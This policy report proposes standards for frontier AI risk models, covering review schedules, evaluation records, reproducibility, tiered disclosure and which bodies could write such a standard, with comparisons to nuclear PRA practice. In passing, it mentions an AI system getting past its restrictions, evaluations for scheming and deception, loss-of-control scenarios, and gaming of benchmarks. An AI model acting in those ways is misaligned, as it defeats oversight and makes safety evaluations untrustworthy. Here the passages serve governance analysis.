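Under the EU Code, developers must update the reports on their most capable models after the triggering events and at least every six months. They can skip a scheduled update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, provides for Risk Reports every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies more on events than on a fixed schedule. It applies when a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning, makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. These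 developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

None of these texts requires developers to recheck each input to a risk model, so a report can be on time and still repeat old estimates.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether developers kept to all of this in 2026, because reports under the Code go to the EU's AI Office and the Californian summaries go to a state agency. OpenAI did respond to events, changing its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach and pausing training again in September. But in both cases an AI system had already got past its restrictions, and a register is supposed to reveal a failing assumption before that happens.

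### An illustrative set of requirements

No standards body has adopted these requirements, and their time limits are invented. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one, except that shorter time limits replace longer ones.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Every 6 months, with a signed statement of what changed or that nothing did | Every 3 months for inputs that could change the decision | Monthly for those inputs, with an outside check once a year |
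| Triggers | List the events that require an update | Give each trigger a measurable level, and start the update within 2 weeks | Estimate how often each trigger would miss a change or give a false alarm |
| Assumption register | Record the main assumptions and their evidence | For each assumption that could change the decision, state what would void it and who watches | Have an outside team look for assumptions that have already failed |
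| Small changes | Log every change in tools, instructions, access, safeguards and weights | Estimate the combined effect of all changes since the last update | Test the combined effect on the live system |
| Maintenance and upgrades | Label each update as one or the other, with reasons | Get an outside review of the changed parts after **every upgrade** | Have the reviewers also check a sample of updates labeled as maintenance |
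| Reuse | Identify the original model and date of each reused result | Retest propensity, and compare uplift and safeguards directly with the original model | Repeat the full analysis if a reused result could change the decision |
| Margin | State how old the evidence will be before the next update | Calculate a margin from that age and an expected rate of growth | Compare past margins with the growth that occurred |
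| Actual settings | Confirm the system's settings from records | Test the live system's access and safeguards | Have an outside team repeat the tests without notice |

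## Documentation and reproducibility for proprietary models

An analyst updating an old estimate and a reviewer checking it both need to know where it came from. Frontier AI developers keep much of that information secret, and they may have withdrawn the AI model before anyone asks.

### What nuclear analysts write down

Each technical element of a nuclear PRA has its own documentation requirements. ASME's training material covers 13 elements for internal events and floods, with a documentation table for each. The NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3* says the documentation should let other people easily reproduce and justify the results. Analysts record their sources, methods, assumptions (with reasons), parameter and model uncertainties, and both interim and final results.

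The interim results matter because different inputs can give the same total. In the extortion example, 600 attempts a year, each with a 30% chance of taking over an account, lead to $18 million of damage, as do 900 attempts with a 20% chance each. A reviewer who sees only the total can't tell which claim the developer is making, or which new evidence would contradict it.

Plant owners keep their full documentation in an archive for audits and inspections, and send the NRC a much shorter package with each request. The package summarizes the method, lists the key assumptions, and gives the peer reviewers' opinion of them. It also identifies any part of the PRA graded below the capability category that the decision needs, and any requirement that the PRA doesn't meet. For each gap, it includes a sensitivity study to show that the gap doesn't matter.

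The NRC expects more when analysts use a newly developed method, meaning one that isn't yet established practice. Peer reviewers must examine the supporting material in detail instead of sampling it, and analysts should resolve all serious findings before using the method. The archive includes the equations, the data and the reasons for choosing those data. If the method came from a vendor, the owner archives what the vendor supplied. Almost every method in AI risk modeling would count as new under this definition, so an AI committee should probably start from the stricter rule.

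Good records are hard to keep even in a mature field. One of the NRC's aims in starting its own Level 3 PRA project was to make PRA information easier to find and understand.

### What an AI risk model would have to record

AI evaluations are unusually sensitive to details that a summary would leave out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a score a lot. A model may respond differently to questions about explosive devices and homemade fireworks, even if testers wrote both to draw out the same dangerous information. The table lists the main records a reviewer would need. It is illustrative, and no standards body has adopted it.

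| Record | Contents | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| AI model and settings | Exact version, fine-tuning, limits on run length, active safeguards | The tested system may differ from the released one |
| Prompts and scaffolding | Full text, tools, network access, automated replies | A single added line can prevent most unwanted actions, as it did for GPT-6 Astra |
| Test sets | Tasks, origin, selection, checks for leaks into training data | A model may have seen the answers |
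| Runs | Number planned, completed, failed and discarded | A developer could report only the favorable runs |
| Graders | Scoring rules, human or AI graders, measured error rates | The scoring rule can dominate the result, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Experts | How analysts chose them, conflicts of interest, exact questions, individual answers, exclusions | A different panel could give a very different estimate |
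| Calculation | Code, software versions, all inputs | Nobody can check the arithmetic otherwise |
| Assumptions | The assumption register, rejected alternatives and the result under each | The choice of method may have decided the outcome |

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe complained that evaluators have no standard reporting template, which makes results hard to compare across models and organizations. They saw better reporting standards as a useful near-term step. A committee could write a template long before it agrees on how to convert test scores into risk estimates.

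### Three meanings of "reproducible"

**Repeating the calculation** means running the developer's code on the recorded inputs and checking that the answer matches. If the risk model uses a simulation, the reviewer also needs the random seed, the starting value that fixes the sequence of random draws. This check doesn't require the AI model, so a reviewer can do it even if the model is closed or withdrawn. It catches arithmetic errors but can't show that the inputs were right.

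**Repeating the evaluation** means testing the AI model again. The result will rarely be identical, so the reviewer needs to know how much variation to expect. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action in 30 of 100 runs and a second team gets 22 of 100. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 6.2 percentage points

so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 runs on each side, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap would mean that something about the test had changed. (The calculation assumes independent runs, and the counts are invented.)

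Outsiders can't repeat most safety evaluations of a closed model without the developer's help, because ordinary customers can't switch off classifiers or select an old internal version. Once the model is withdrawn, nobody can repeat them unless the developer has kept a snapshot. Besides the weights, the snapshot has to include the safeguards, the scaffolding, the test environment and any AI models that served as graders, since those may disappear too. The snapshot contains another copy of the weights that someone could steal, so the developer should store it offline.

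Keeping the transcripts is much cheaper and still lets a second team regrade the old runs and find events that the first graders missed. The team can't learn from them how the model would have behaved with a different prompt.

**Rebuilding the estimate** means that a separate team starts from the same question and chooses its own scenarios, structure and experts. Nobody should expect the two estimates to match exactly. If they are close, Jackson and colleagues argue, confidence in both should increase. If they are far apart, the gap helps identify which structural assumptions matter most.

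This is the strongest of the three checks, and a team can attempt it for a closed model. But if both teams rely on the developer's evaluation results, they share any errors in those results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second team has to rely on those results if the model has been withdrawn and there is no snapshot. A standard should therefore require developers to state which kind of reproduction has been done and who did it.

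### Trade secrets and hazardous detail

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a risk model secret. Prompts, scaffolding and usage data can reveal trade secrets. A detailed risk model can also help attackers, for instance by showing which step of an attack benefits most from AI or which safeguard is weakest.

A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect most trade secrets, because the damage comes mainly from competitors learning them. Hazardous details need tighter control, because a single leak could contribute to an attack that no lawsuit would undo. Developers shouldn't be able to justify withholding a trade secret from a regulator by calling it hazardous.

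The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some test prompts and hiding the rest, because published questions can leak into the training data of later models and developers can game a test whose design they know. Suppose a developer publishes 100 of 400 tasks, chosen at random, and a later model solves 80% of the published tasks but only 60% of the hidden ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the model has probably seen the published tasks.

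#### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. The workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted access to depend on a reader's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its parameter values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

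Publishing a risk model's structure and withholding its numbers seems right for readers who want to know whether the analysts missed a pathway. But it doesn't let anyone repeat the calculation, and for a biological weapon the list of steps may be the most dangerous part to publish. Developers should therefore choose a disclosure tier for each item separately, whether it is a number or part of the structure.

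#### Secure review

Some material is too sensitive to send to anyone, but reviewers can examine it at the developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) lists three ways to manage auditors' access: tiers, clean rooms (controlled environments for handling sensitive material), and limits on the time and rate of access. The paper acknowledges that technical information improves the review but increases the security risk. Using the company's own auditors reduces that risk but makes the review less independent.

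#### Commitments fixed in advance

A developer can prove, without publishing its scoring rules, that it didn't change them after seeing the results. Before the test, it runs the file containing the rules through a hash function, which converts the file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. A reviewer who later sees the file repeats the conversion. If anyone has changed even one character, the strings won't match.

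The developer has to add random text to short files. Otherwise, if a file contains only a whole-number percentage, an outsider could try all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer should also number its commitments, or it could make ten and reveal only the one that turned out well. Neither the commitments nor these precautions show that the rules were good.

#### Redaction with reasons

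California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention requirement preserves the text but doesn't require anyone to keep the AI model in working order.

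The reason given for a redaction also doesn't show how much the redaction matters. Suppose the developer in the extortion example replaces the 30% chance of taking over an account with a range of 25% to 35%. A reader can then calculate that the AI model adds between $5 million and $11 million of damage a year. If the limit is $10 million, someone with access to the real figure has to check whether the AI model passes. If the limit is $20 million, the published range is enough to show that it does.

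#### Protection for candid records

Thorough records can create legal trouble for a developer, because a lawyer suing after an incident could use its list of rejected alternatives and known gaps. Workshop participants suggested safe-harbor rules to protect organizations that disclose a risk scenario before a mitigation is in place, since organizations otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it. Participants also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

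The protection should cover the disclosure but not the developer's response to the risk. Otherwise a developer could record a serious danger, do nothing about it and escape liability.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Up to the end of 2025, outside reviews mostly covered narrow technical questions. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR evaluated models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for offensive cyber abilities. Developers also obtained security certifications. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking companies' wider controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The reviews also largely excluded risks from companies' internal use of unreleased models.

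These reviews can increase confidence in particular inputs to a risk model without testing the whole estimate. They can also leave the final product untested, as AISI's review of GPT-5.5 did, so an analyst shouldn't cite such a review as evidence for safeguards that the developer repaired afterwards.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI pledged to match this. That could be a large improvement, but companies often restrict what their own employees can see, so "employee-level" needs a definition. Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors might need into four kinds:

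- **Structural:** safety policies and organization charts.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, system documentation and the design of controls.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, incident records and internal test results.
- **Technical:** evaluations, logs, code and infrastructure.

Without incident records and logs, an evaluator could confirm that a developer has a rule for pausing training after an alert, but not whether staff followed it. Evaluators also need to choose their own samples, because a developer that picks the transcripts can leave out the worst ones.

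Under the NRC's nuclear guidance, peer reviewers have to describe the scope of their review and justify leaving out any requirement within it. An AI standard could copy this safeguard and could also have reviewers list what they asked to see and didn't get. Readers would then know whether reviewers who reported no problems had searched the logs or only seen a slide presentation.

### An illustrative set of requirements

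No standards body has adopted these requirements, and the retention periods are invented, except for the five-year period, which comes from SB 53. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | List the inputs, assumptions and sources behind each main result | Record the interim result of every step | Have an outside reviewer trace a sample of results back to the raw data |
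| Evaluation records | Record the model version, settings, prompts, number of runs and graders | Account for failed and discarded runs, and keep all transcripts | Record the complete test environment, so that another team could rebuild it |
| Rejected alternatives | List them, with reasons | Give the result under each one that could change the decision | Have an outside team propose others |
| Reproduction | Someone outside the modeling team **repeats the calculation** | An outside team **repeats the evaluations** that could change the decision | A separate team **rebuilds the estimate** |
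| Retention | Keep code, inputs and unredacted documents for 5 years | Keep a working snapshot for 2 years after withdrawal | Test once a year that the snapshot still runs |
| Fixed commitments | Date the scoring rules before testing | Publish numbered hashes of the rules and hidden test sets | Deposit the files with an outside body before testing |
| Redaction | Give the type of each redaction and the reason for it | Have an outside reviewer confirm that no redaction hides something that could change the decision | Give a regulator or trusted technical body the full text |
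| Reviewers' access | State what reviewers saw, and what they requested but did not get | Provide all four kinds of information, and let reviewers choose their samples | Let reviewers publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, apart from agreed redactions |

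## Who could write the standard

The requirements in the earlier tables are only proposals until an organization settles their wording, publishes them and answers questions about what they mean. ASME and ANS did this for reactors through an open but slow process. Several existing and planned bodies could try it for AI risk models, though each lacks something the nuclear committee had.

### How the nuclear committee works

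Volunteers on a joint committee write the ASME/ANS standard, and their employers pay for their time. Those employers include plant owners, reactor vendors, consulting firms, national laboratories and the NRC. Because NRC staff are on the committee, many of the regulator's objections come up before publication, although the staff still attach exceptions afterwards.

Both societies follow the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits US standards developers. For safety standards, ANSI usually considers a committee balanced if no single interest holds more than a third of the seats. Suppose an AI committee has 24 members, eight of them from frontier AI developers, and a draft needs two-thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, the developers need eight more votes to pass a draft but only one more to block it.

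That ally might be easy to find, because an auditor who earns most of her income from developers could hold a seat meant for independent experts. Some people also have more than one role. Tino Cuéllar co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing its frontier AI law. He also represented Anthropic, as its head of global affairs, at a September meeting with King Charles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). This isn't improper, but a committee would have to decide which interest such a member represents.

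Committee members who vote against a draft give their reasons, and the committee has to consider those reasons along with public comments. Appeals cover only procedure, so losing a technical argument isn't grounds for an appeal.

ASME began work on its standard in 1998 and published the first edition in April 2002, although analysts had been building reactor PRAs since the 1970s. That edition covered only accidents that start inside a plant running at power. ANS wrote separate standards for fires and for external hazards such as earthquakes, and the societies later combined them. An AI committee could also start with one kind of harm. Cyberattacks are the obvious choice because analysts have the most data on them.

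### How a regulator adopts a text

The NRC makes some ASME codes for pressure vessels and piping legally binding by incorporating them into its regulations, with conditions, but it endorses the PRA standard only in guidance.

Incorporating a standard into regulation gives it more force but usually ties the law to one dated edition, so the regulator must amend the regulation before a newer edition applies. Guidance is easier to revise, and an AI regulator would probably want to start with it. Even so, the NRC's guide still endorsed a 2009 text in August 2025.

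Under either method, a regulator can accept part of a standard. An AI regulator might adopt the requirements on documentation and safeguards but replace the rule for dropping scenarios with a stricter one. A weak compromise in the committee then matters less, because the regulator can fix that clause without rewriting the rest.

### Formal standards committees

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. Both the US and China take part, and a standard from SC 42 would have the widest international standing. But a committee with members from rival governments is a poor place to discuss how an AI model helps someone build a weapon. SC 42 has also written mostly general management standards so far. ISO's tracks for developing a standard run from 18 to 36 months.

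CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. The European Commission asked it for standards to support the AI Act, mainly on high-risk uses such as hiring. JTC 21 missed the original deadline of April 2025. A standard for frontier AI risk models would need a new request and different experts, but it could have more legal effect than one from any of the other candidates.

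An ANSI-accredited developer such as IEEE, ASTM, UL or ASME itself would come closest to the nuclear arrangement. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that UL published in 2020, is a useful precedent. It requires a safety case and sets out what the case must address, but leaves product design to the manufacturer.

Finding members would be the hard part for any of these organizations. In nuclear power, plant owners employed many PRA analysts, and others worked in universities and government laboratories. In AI, a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and a small nonprofit can't easily lend an expert to a committee for several years. Without public money for independent members, a committee could be formally balanced while developers' staff did most of the drafting.

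A committee could publish draft requirements for comment and leave the hazardous information to a body with security clearances. That information is in worked examples, test sets and descriptions of which obstacles stop would-be weapon makers. A requirement to give a range for the number of attempts, or to test the complete safeguard stack, doesn't help an attacker.

### Government institutes

The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, was called CAISI until an executive order on terminology. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI produced ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. It wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and took comments from a task group in NIST's industry consortium.

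The work followed a NIST workshop in May, and the agencies published the practices in October. Five months is much shorter than ASME's four years, but writing ten practices is much less work than writing a full standard. The process gave outsiders no vote. CAISSI is independent of the developers, but it is part of an administration whose president has called AI safety warnings a "hoax", as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts.

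*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on October 12, 2026, sets out AISI's plan to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI states that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. It is well suited to this role because it has three years of experience in testing frontier models, and its own incident in July gave it direct evidence of how an evaluation can go wrong.

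AISI's weakness is that developers can refuse to give it access to their models. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in UK regulation. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept a recent Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill may hesitate to write requirements they dislike.

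CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out that government institutes have access to national security information that frontier AI developers lack. CEPA also warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. An international network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, but not China, is one forum for avoiding this. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July.

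### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports on evaluations and outside assessment. It can draw on the people who run the tests, and it can work quickly. But its members are the companies whose risk models the standard would cover, and its reports don't go through an open vote.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body, a US-led organization that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could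 soon converge on such a body, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices then being made.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead with a standards authority without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had announced what enforcement powers it would have.

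The companies don't appear to have launched the authority yet. In late September, the original account, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, cited unnamed sources and gave the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date. Earlier that month, OpenAI had confirmed only that the companies were working on the idea.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. But a developer that disliked one of the new authority's rules could leave. The authority's text also wouldn't count as a consensus standard under US federal policy unless people outside the industry could take part, object and appeal.

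### The dispute over self-regulation

The case for an industry body is mostly practical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports Hassabis's view that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract talented staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. He is probably right about the cost, but industry can fund the body without controlling it. Nuclear licensees, for example, pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget but have no vote on its decisions.

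Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his Cohere post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry. Cohere competes with these developers and would gain from lighter rules, but he could still be right about their incentives.

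A standard could shut out smaller firms. If a Category II analysis cost $5 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 5% for one that earns $100 million. Grading reduces the problem if a small developer with a less capable model can stop at a cheap Category I bound, but makes it worse if the large developers write the rule for who may stop there.

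#### Antitrust exemptions

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised a related objection in September. He argued that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are seeking barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

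Accounts differ on how broad an antitrust exemption AI companies have sought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing doctrine allows competitors to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk.

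A standard for risk models needs much less legal protection than an agreement to slow down. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less, but competitors have long written technical standards together. A US law from 2004 also limits antitrust damages against standards organizations that notify the government and use open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, though it doesn't protect the participating companies. An ANSI-style committee could therefore probably start work without a new exemption.

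Open procedures don't rule out abuse. In the 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the relevant rule. He helped draft a question to ASME about the rule, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply implying that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982, the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

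The abuse happened in an interpretation of the rule, after the committee had voted on the text. An AI standard would raise many questions of interpretation, such as whether a particular set of experts counts as "separate groups". Balance and conflict-of-interest rules should also apply to the people who answer those questions.

Stan also mentions criticism of self-policing from Bill Gates, who considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and from Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. Unlike Gomez, neither runs a competing AI developer.

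### What would give the text force

Industry leaders readily endorse general principles. In December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. One principle gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that the document isn't designed to shape future regulation. A reviewer also couldn't fail a risk model for breaching it. Developers would have to do more to meet a checkable standard, so they will need a reason to follow it.

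**European Union.** When the European Commission accepts a harmonized standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity with the legal duties it covers. The AI Act extends this presumption to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can comply in another way, but they must show that their method is adequate, so they have a strong incentive to follow the standard.

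**US federal government.** A 1995 law and OMB's Circular A-119 direct agencies to use consensus standards where practical, instead of writing their own. The policy matters only once an agency has something to regulate or buy. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so procurement looks like the most direct route. One approach RAND lists for enforcing AI security is a program that authorizes developers for federal use. Such a program could require a risk analysis at a stated grade.

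The White House and several leading developers have also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company promises internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The company chooses the auditor, who needs no government license. Cato adds that the FTC might act against a company that breaks its public promises. A standard would make those promises easier to enforce, because a claim to have "robust internal controls" is too vague to prove or disprove.

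**US states.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A developer could satisfy this with a weak explanation, but failing to discuss a recognized standard would be conspicuous. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

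An auditor whose only criteria are the developer's own policies can confirm that staff followed a procedure, but not that the procedure produced a good risk estimate. But Illinois's schedule leaves little time to write a standard. A committee that started in January 2027 and took as long as ASME would finish in 2031. Even ISO's 36-month track would end in 2030, so the first auditors will have to work from interim guidance.

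**Australia.** On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced plans for mandatory AI Standards, which a new regulator would enforce with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and responding to updated standards. The announcement followed a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. It included no draft legislation, start date or thresholds for which companies are covered. The regulator would need a detailed text soon and might prefer to adopt one from abroad.

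### Comparing the candidates and dividing the work

The ratings in the table are judgments based on how each existing body works now and on published plans for the proposed authority.

| Body | Expertise in frontier AI risk | Independence from developers | Speed | Hazardous information | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Moderate, mostly in management systems | Fairly high: countries vote | Slow | Poor | Indirect, through national adoption |
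| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Moderate, mostly in high-risk uses | Fairly high | Slow, and already late once | Poor | **Strongest**, if the Commission cites the standard |
| IEEE, ASTM, UL or an engineering society | Has to be recruited | High if the committee is truly balanced | Slow to moderate | Poor, but most requirements aren't sensitive | US agencies prefer such texts where practical |
| CAISSI | High | High, but exposed to politics | **Fast** | **Good** | Voluntary |
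| UK AISI | High | High, but depends on developers for access | **Fast** | **Good** | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | **Highest** | Low | **Fast** | Good among members | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Potentially the highest | Low without outside oversight | Potentially fast | Unknown | Unknown |

No candidate is strong in every column, so several bodies will probably have to share the work, as the nuclear committee, the NRC and peer reviewers do.

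For AI, the most promising arrangement would start with AISI and CAISSI, which could publish interim practices within months and keep the sensitive test sets and worked examples. Developers, through the Frontier Model Forum or the new authority, could contribute drafts and test them on real models. An ANSI-accredited society would then take the text through a balanced committee, and JTC 21 could adapt the result for Europe or SC 42 for the rest of the world. Regulators would choose the risk thresholds and the minimum grade for each decision, because those choices determine how much danger the public has to accept.

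RAND's list also includes an industry-led consortium that certifies compliant firms, which is close to what the three companies plan. Such a consortium may well produce a text first, since it has the money and needs no legislation. A regulator could then give that text to an open committee as a draft. Letting one body write the requirements, certify the auditors and rule on disputed interpretations would be riskier, because the companies under review would influence every stage.

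## The objection that such a standard is premature

Several critics think analysts know too little about AI risk to standardize how they model it. ASME began writing its standard more than twenty years after engineers published the first full risk assessment of a reactor, whereas the first detailed models of AI-enabled cyberattacks date from December 2025. The critics give different reasons for their view, and some rule out much more than others.

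### Failures that nobody can list

Fault trees work for pumps because pumps break down at random and engineers have measured how often. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software bugs come from the design and remain until someone changes it, so random failure rates are the wrong kind of evidence. For software, safety engineers instead set a reliability target for each safety function and require more rigorous development methods for stricter targets. Khlaaf doubts that such methods are enough for AI, because developers design only the learning process and don't specify what the model learns.

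Another problem is that developers of general-purpose AI models haven't defined the conditions in which their models should operate. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf considers the risk of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate because their operating conditions are undefined, and she proposes assessing each intended use separately. Jackson and colleagues agree that nobody can bound the failures of frontier AI systems the way engineers bound those of nuclear and aerospace systems.

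A risk model for misuse avoids part of this objection. In the extortion example, analysts model the criminals, the victims and the safeguards, and represent the AI model only as a change in the criminals' chances of success, so they don't need a fault tree of its internals. Khlaaf's remedy doesn't fit this case well, because criminals ignore the intended use.

Her objection is much stronger for loss of control, where the AI system starts the accident and analysts can't list everything it might do. Adding up the risk from the listed scenarios then gives only a lower bound on the total risk.

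### Probabilities without outcomes

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) identifies three ways to justify a probability: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgment. For asteroid strikes, scientists can draw on thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects them to large ones. For human extinction caused by AI, they have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so they can rely only on judgment.

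Judgments about AI risk vary widely. Participants in a 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

Track records can't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better, a judge would need roughly 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

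This matters for risk models that multiply several small probabilities. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The second forecaster would give 1% for each, so her estimate for the whole attack would be 1 in a million instead of 1 in a billion. She could have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor aim this argument at extinction forecasts in public policy. They accept forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects, because people can check those against actual outcomes. Extortion happens often enough that forecasts of it resemble the ones they accept, while forecasts of a biological attack that kills thousands are closer to extinction forecasts.

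Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but analysts build these models to help prevent the outcomes. Their workshop found no solution, though participants suggested two partial checks:

- **Check the model's stability.** Analysts can vary the inputs, or replace one group of experts with another, and see whether the same inputs still matter most. A stable model can still be wrong, but it is less vulnerable to errors in any one estimate.
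- **Test one part at a time.** Analysts can predict the result of an uplift trial from the risk model before they add the trial's data to it.

The laboratory trial of novices shows how the second check could expose errors in a risk model before an attack occurs. Novices succeeded far less often than the trial's designers had planned for, both with and without AI. A risk model built on the planned rates would have been badly wrong about both the baseline and the uplift.

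### False authority and early rules

Attaching a number to a weak estimate can make it look authoritative. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise figures, and policymakers then turn the figures back into vague fears. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the NRC of letting plant owners reduce safety margins based on incomplete and inaccurate probability assessments.

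A risk model can also hide disagreement among experts. Suppose they agree on the chance of success at each step of an attack but not on the yearly damage, because some expect victims to improve their defenses and others expect profitable attacks to attract more criminals. If analysts ask only about the steps and assume that everything else stays fixed, the result will look like a consensus. A standard could require analysts to also ask the experts to estimate yearly damage, and to explain any large gap between those estimates and the model's estimate.

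Workshop participants were already worried about developers gaming benchmarks. Gaming would get worse if a standard converted benchmark scores directly into estimates of damage, because developers would gain more from training for the test.

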